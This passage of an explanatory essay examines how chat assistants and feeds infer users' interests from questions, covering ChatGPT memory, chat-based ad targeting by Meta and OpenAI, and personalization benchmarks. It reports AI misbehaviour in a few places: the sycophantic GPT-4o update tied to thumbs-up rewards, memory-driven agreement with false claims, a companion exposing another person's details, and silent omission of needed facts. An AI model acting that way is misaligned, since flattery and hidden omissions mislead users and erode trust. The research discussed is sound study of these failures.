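Meta's *User Control* lists several tools that come close to what the sister wants. Users can hide posts containing chosen words, but hiding the group's name could hide the police warning too. They can snooze suggested posts for 30 days, but this removes suggestions on every subject and may last through the week when her brother needs her. They can also choose favorite accounts and read those in a separate feed. The sister could choose a charity that helps families as a favorite and ask for less about the group elsewhere. This would give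 her most of what she wanted if the charity covered the news she cared about.

A YouTube custom feed could be even closer. She could ask for news reports about the group and advice for relatives, with nothing made by the group itself, and open the feed only when she felt able to. This would keep the subject off her home page at first, though watching the videos might bring it back. The feed also wouldn't alert her, so she would have to keep checking it. To avoid that, she would need a way to ask to hear nothing until something specific happened, such as a police warning or a member's arrest, and the system would have to recognize the event.

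## Chat assistants that infer interests from questions

The sister could ask a chat assistant for such an alert in one sentence and explain about her brother in the next. But people often leave out the reason for a question, because the assistant can answer without it. Suppose Tom asks an assistant, "What are the side effects of sertraline?" because his mother started taking this antidepressant last week. His question is direct evidence that he wants to know the side effects, but much weaker evidence that he takes the drug, would like to take it or wants to hear more about antidepressants.

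Suppose 100 people ask Tom's question. Perhaps 45 take sertraline, 20 are deciding whether to, 20 are asking about a relative or friend, and 15 are studying the drug or writing about it. An assistant that recorded "takes sertraline" would be wrong about 55 of them. "Interested in sertraline" would be right about all 100 if it meant only that they wanted to know something. But a recommender usually treats an interest as something a person would like more of, and that could be wrong for most of them.

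### From a question to a stored memory

Tom's reason for asking only slightly changes the answer. Sertraline commonly causes nausea and trouble sleeping, whoever takes it. An assistant that knew about his mother could add that older people are more likely to develop low sodium levels, but it could tell anyone this. The reason matters more when the assistant saves a note about Tom for later conversations.

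OpenAI's ChatGPT at first saved notes about users mainly when they gave it a clear cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that builds memories from past chats without being asked, and launched a much more capable version in June 2026. Memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

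An assistant could summarize Tom's question in several ways, with different results months later:

| Note | Possible later result |
|---|---|
| Takes sertraline | When Tom has a headache, the assistant warns him against ibuprofen, which can cause bleeding in people on sertraline |
| Interested in antidepressants | He gets suggestions about treatments for depression |
| Asked about sertraline because his mother takes it | The assistant uses the note when he asks about her health |
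| Asked about sertraline once, reason unknown | The assistant asks whom the question concerns if it becomes relevant |

The third note is the most useful, but the assistant can write it only if Tom mentioned his mother. Otherwise, his question supports no more than the fourth.

OpenAI's three goals for memory are carrying useful context forward, following people's preferences and staying current. Its own tests show large gains on all three. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that factual recall rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent in 2026, and that following preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 percent. The score for staying current rose from 52.2 to 75.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. None of these goals concerns why a person asked about something. A system could score highly on recall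 by reliably bringing up sertraline whenever Tom mentioned his health.

Tom can correct a mistaken note if he finds it. ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers, and they can edit it or select "Don't mention this again". But OpenAI warns that the summary may leave things out, and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that influenced it. Deleting the chat about sertraline wouldn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Tom could avoid the problem by asking in a temporary chat, which doesn't create memories, but he would have to realize beforehand that an assistant might misinterpret an ordinary question.

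### Chats as evidence for advertising and recommendations

A mistaken note can also affect what people see outside the conversation. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16 of that year it would use conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, which had more than a billion monthly users, to personalize posts, videos and ads on its other services. In Meta's example, the company may learn from someone's chat about hiking that she is interested in it, just as it would if she had liked a page about hiking. She might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

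A chat assistant that guesses people are interested in what they ask about will be right about many of them. But a question may not express approval the way liking a page does. A woman might ask whether hiking is safe with a heart condition because her father insists on going, and ads for boots would be of no use to her.

Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, religious or political views, sexual orientation and several other sensitive topics to show people ads. That should keep antidepressant ads away from Tom. But the promise covers only ads, so Meta could still use the same conversations to choose posts and videos. If the worried sister asked Meta AI how the group recruits people, she might see no ads about the group but still find its films in her feed.

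Nusca (2025), in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*, reported that users could not opt out. In October 2025, 36 organizations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate and suspend the practice (EPIC, *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising*, 2025). Instagram still changed its privacy policy on the planned date. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, notes that the policy also covers information that other people give Meta AI about a user. Instagram could therefore add what Tom writes about his mother to the information it holds on her.

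OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI says they don't influence the answers. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads, so someone researching recipes may see an ad for meal kits.

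Unlike Meta, OpenAI lets people turn this personalization off. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that those who do will see ads based only on the current chat. People who leave it on may see ads chosen partly from past chats and memory.

OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on November 20, 2026, rule out ads in conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a family member or a close friend. This is a sensible way to handle an unknown motive, because the system doesn't have to work out who is ill. Tom's conversation should have no ads, at least once he mentions his mother. But a passing reference to a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily exclude ads. The rule also governs where an ad appears, and doesn't by itself prevent a memory from Tom's health chat from affecting which ad he sees next month, when he asks for help planning a quiet weekend. OpenAI also accepts some approved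 health advertisers in the United States, including sellers of dietary supplements and medical tests.

When an ad system uses a note such as "interested in antidepressants", it may have no record of the conversation's tone or of what Tom was worried about. This missing context matters little in the recipe example, because most people who ask for recipes intend to cook. Inferring interest from a question is much less reliable for drugs, debts, crimes and extremist groups, which people often ask about because they hope to avoid them.

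### Telling a user's preferences from other people's

In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether assistants can work out preferences that people reveal only in passing. They used a language model to create 1,000 imaginary users with more than 20,000 preferences, which the users rarely state directly. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that shows what she likes to eat. The assistant then has to choose among four reasonable answers to a new question, only one of which suits that user.

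OpenAI's models at the time, including GPT-5, chose correctly in only 37 to 48 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Removing unrelated conversations from the history made no significant difference, so interpreting the evidence seems to be harder for the models than finding it.

The test includes messages written by other people and hypothetical examples that users try out, since assistants often mistake these for facts about the user. Across all the models, accuracy averaged 42.1 percent for users' own preferences but only 17.5 percent when the models had to tell other people's preferences from the user's. The second figure varied widely, by 11.7 points either way, so it suggests that the models had little ability to make the distinction Tom needs but doesn't show that they did worse than guessing. Accuracy was lower in conversations about physical health (32.9 percent)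 than in ones resembling therapy (44.7 percent).

The models did best when a user's preferences matched a stereotype of people like them (48.9 percent) and worst when they contradicted one (33.0 percent). If most people who ask about sertraline's side effects take the drug, a model that defaults to what is typical would probably infer that Tom takes it himself.

Newer results make the overall scores harder to interpret. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the same test to Qwen3.5, a large model. It chose correctly 56.9 percent of the time with the full history and 44.6 percent with no history, so some of the right answers must be easy to guess. When it had to write its own answers, the full history didn't help. Another model rated how well these answers fitted the user on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score was 0.23 with the history and 0.26 without it. A real conversation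 offers no list of answers to choose from, so the second result is closer to what Tom would experience.

Scores from model judges need some caution because *APM* (2026) found that such judges tend to reward well-written answers whether or not they suit the user.

Lu and colleagues also tried to test gifts directly. In one example, an imaginary user says she has got into jasmine tea and later buys some, for herself in one version and as a birthday present for her sister in the other. She then asks what to buy for herself. According to the answer key, the model should suggest more tea in the first version and something completely new in the second. Across ten such pairs, Qwen got every purchase for the user right and every gift wrong, while a second model, DeepSeek, got one gift right.

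Lu and colleagues caution against concluding from this that assistants mistake gifts for the user's own taste. The user had already said that she liked jasmine tea, so recommending it was reasonable in both versions. All ten memories also correctly recorded that the tea was for her sister. A better test would leave out the earlier remark, so that the gift was the only evidence about tea.

Other parts of the experiment show more clearly that recording a fact isn't enough. The memory system that Lu and colleagues built stores each claim about a user with the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and whether it still holds. When users withdrew a preference, the system recorded this correctly in all ten cases, but Qwen's answers reflected it in only one and DeepSeek's in two. These are small tests with invented users, but they suggest that Tom could explain about his mother, see the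 explanation in his memory summary, and still get advice meant for someone on sertraline.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that an assistant may also make the opposite mistake and apply a user's own preferences to other people, or to a decision they share. If Tom prefers natural remedies, the assistant might play down his mother's need for her prescription. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) described an AI companion that put details of his academic life into material about somebody else, sometimes without first checking whose information the material contained.

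Unlike a video site that has only its log, an assistant can ask. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover unstated preferences through conversation, although success varied considerably by task. Asking "Is this for you or for someone else?" would settle Tom's case. It would also annoy people who wanted a quick answer, so an assistant might save the question for when it is about to store a note or give advice that depends on one.

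### Over-personalization

An assistant can also use a correct memory where it doesn't belong. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) call this over-personalization, and in *OP-Bench* they tested for it with 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 people. They compared six language models with and without four kinds of memory. Adding memory reduced the models' scores by 26.2 to 61.1 percent.

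Some "baiting" questions resembled something in the assistant's memory of the user but weren't about the user. For example, an assistant that had stored Tom's question might be asked to explain, for a school lesson, how antidepressants work. On these questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.6 out of 100 without memory, 59.0 with a simple system that retrieves passages from old conversations, and 36.6 with MEMOS, a more elaborate system.

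The near-perfect score without memory is unsurprising, because a model with no information about a user can't bring up her personal details. When GPT-4o-mini used memory to answer questions about past conversations, a model judge gave it 77.9 with MEMOS and 48.7 with simple retrieval. But across the whole over-personalization test, it scored 41.9 with MEMOS and 56.0 with simple retrieval, so a developer who compared the two systems by recall alone would choose the one that over-personalizes more.

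Memory also made the models more likely to agree with false statements related to a user's profile. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 for resisting these statements without memory and between 37.8 and 44.4 with it. This drop is more worrying than the one on baiting questions, because a model without memory could have made the same errors. Hu and colleagues found that models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after adjusting for length. Filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly, and often made the models worse at using relevant ones.

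An assistant that stores a preference may also leave out information the user needs. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes a test in which a user says in one chat that official paperwork is stressful. The model notes that the user is "not good with numbers", then answers an unrelated question in a later chat. The test changes only the note, so any difference in the answer comes from what the assistant believes about the user. The paper found that such notes can lead an assistant to omit facts that matter to a decision without telling the user. If Tom had once complained that medical leaflets frightened him, he might get a shorter list of side effects and not know that anything was missing.

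Researchers' ability to detect such errors depends on how they score answers. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) fails any answer that ignores the user's preference. This is reasonable when the preference ought to affect the answer, but a test made up only of such cases can't show whether an assistant leaves a preference out when it should. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) is better suited to testing this because it asks models to decide whether a preference should dominate the answer, support it or play no part.

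### What follow-ups and thumbs-ups mean

Developers also need to know whether an answer was good, but conversations give them ambiguous evidence. Suppose Tom reads the list of side effects and writes, "What about dizziness?" He may be curious about one more symptom, or he may be asking because his mother just stumbled on the stairs. He may also have overlooked dizziness in the list, or be annoyed that the assistant left it out.

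A developer who counted follow-up questions as a sign of success would give the assistant credit in all four cases. Silence is also ambiguous, since Tom may leave because he has his answer or because he has given up. His words can provide information that a click couldn't. "That isn't what I asked" clearly expresses dissatisfaction, and "she's dizzy this morning" shows who the question is about and why it is urgent.

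Many assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which seem to offer a more direct judgment. OpenAI discovered a problem with them in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

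In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had trained an update with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI also said that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

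OpenAI's pre-release checks had mostly looked good, including a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the model.

A thumbs-up from Tom would be just as hard to interpret, because it would reflect how he felt about the answer when he read it. If the assistant told him that side effects were rare and his mother would be fine, he might press the button out of relief. A complete list that included the warning signs of low sodium might frighten him, and he might not press it. The list would be more useful, but he would find that out only if his mother became ill.

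### What developers aim for and what they measure

OpenAI states in its advertising principles that it doesn't optimize for time spent. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do than about how long they stay. But it also said it looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

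As on video sites, return visits are better evidence of preference than time spent, but worry can also bring people back. Tom might ask about his mother's symptoms every night for a month even if the answers only calm him briefly and don't help him.

In March 2026, OpenAI used similar measures in an early report on its advertising test. It said that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, that people rarely dismissed them and that they were becoming more relevant. The trust result is somewhat reassuring, but the low dismissal rate is weaker evidence because few people use feedback controls of any kind. None of these measures would show how often an ad resulted from a mistaken guess about why someone had asked a question.

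Anthropic's standard for its assistant Claude is closer to endorsement. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, but Claude should treat her differently if she has said she wants to improve her skills. The constitution also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for what the friend adds to their lives and not out of compulsion.

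That standard is harder to measure than return visits. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues used software to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might be distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so a developer guided by those ratings could encourage reliance that people would later regret.

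To find out whether Tom endorses his nightly questions, Anthropic or OpenAI would have to ask him at a calmer moment, perhaps a few weeks later, whether he was glad he had asked those questions. He might say that the first few helped him look after his mother, but that he wishes he had called her doctor instead of asking the rest.
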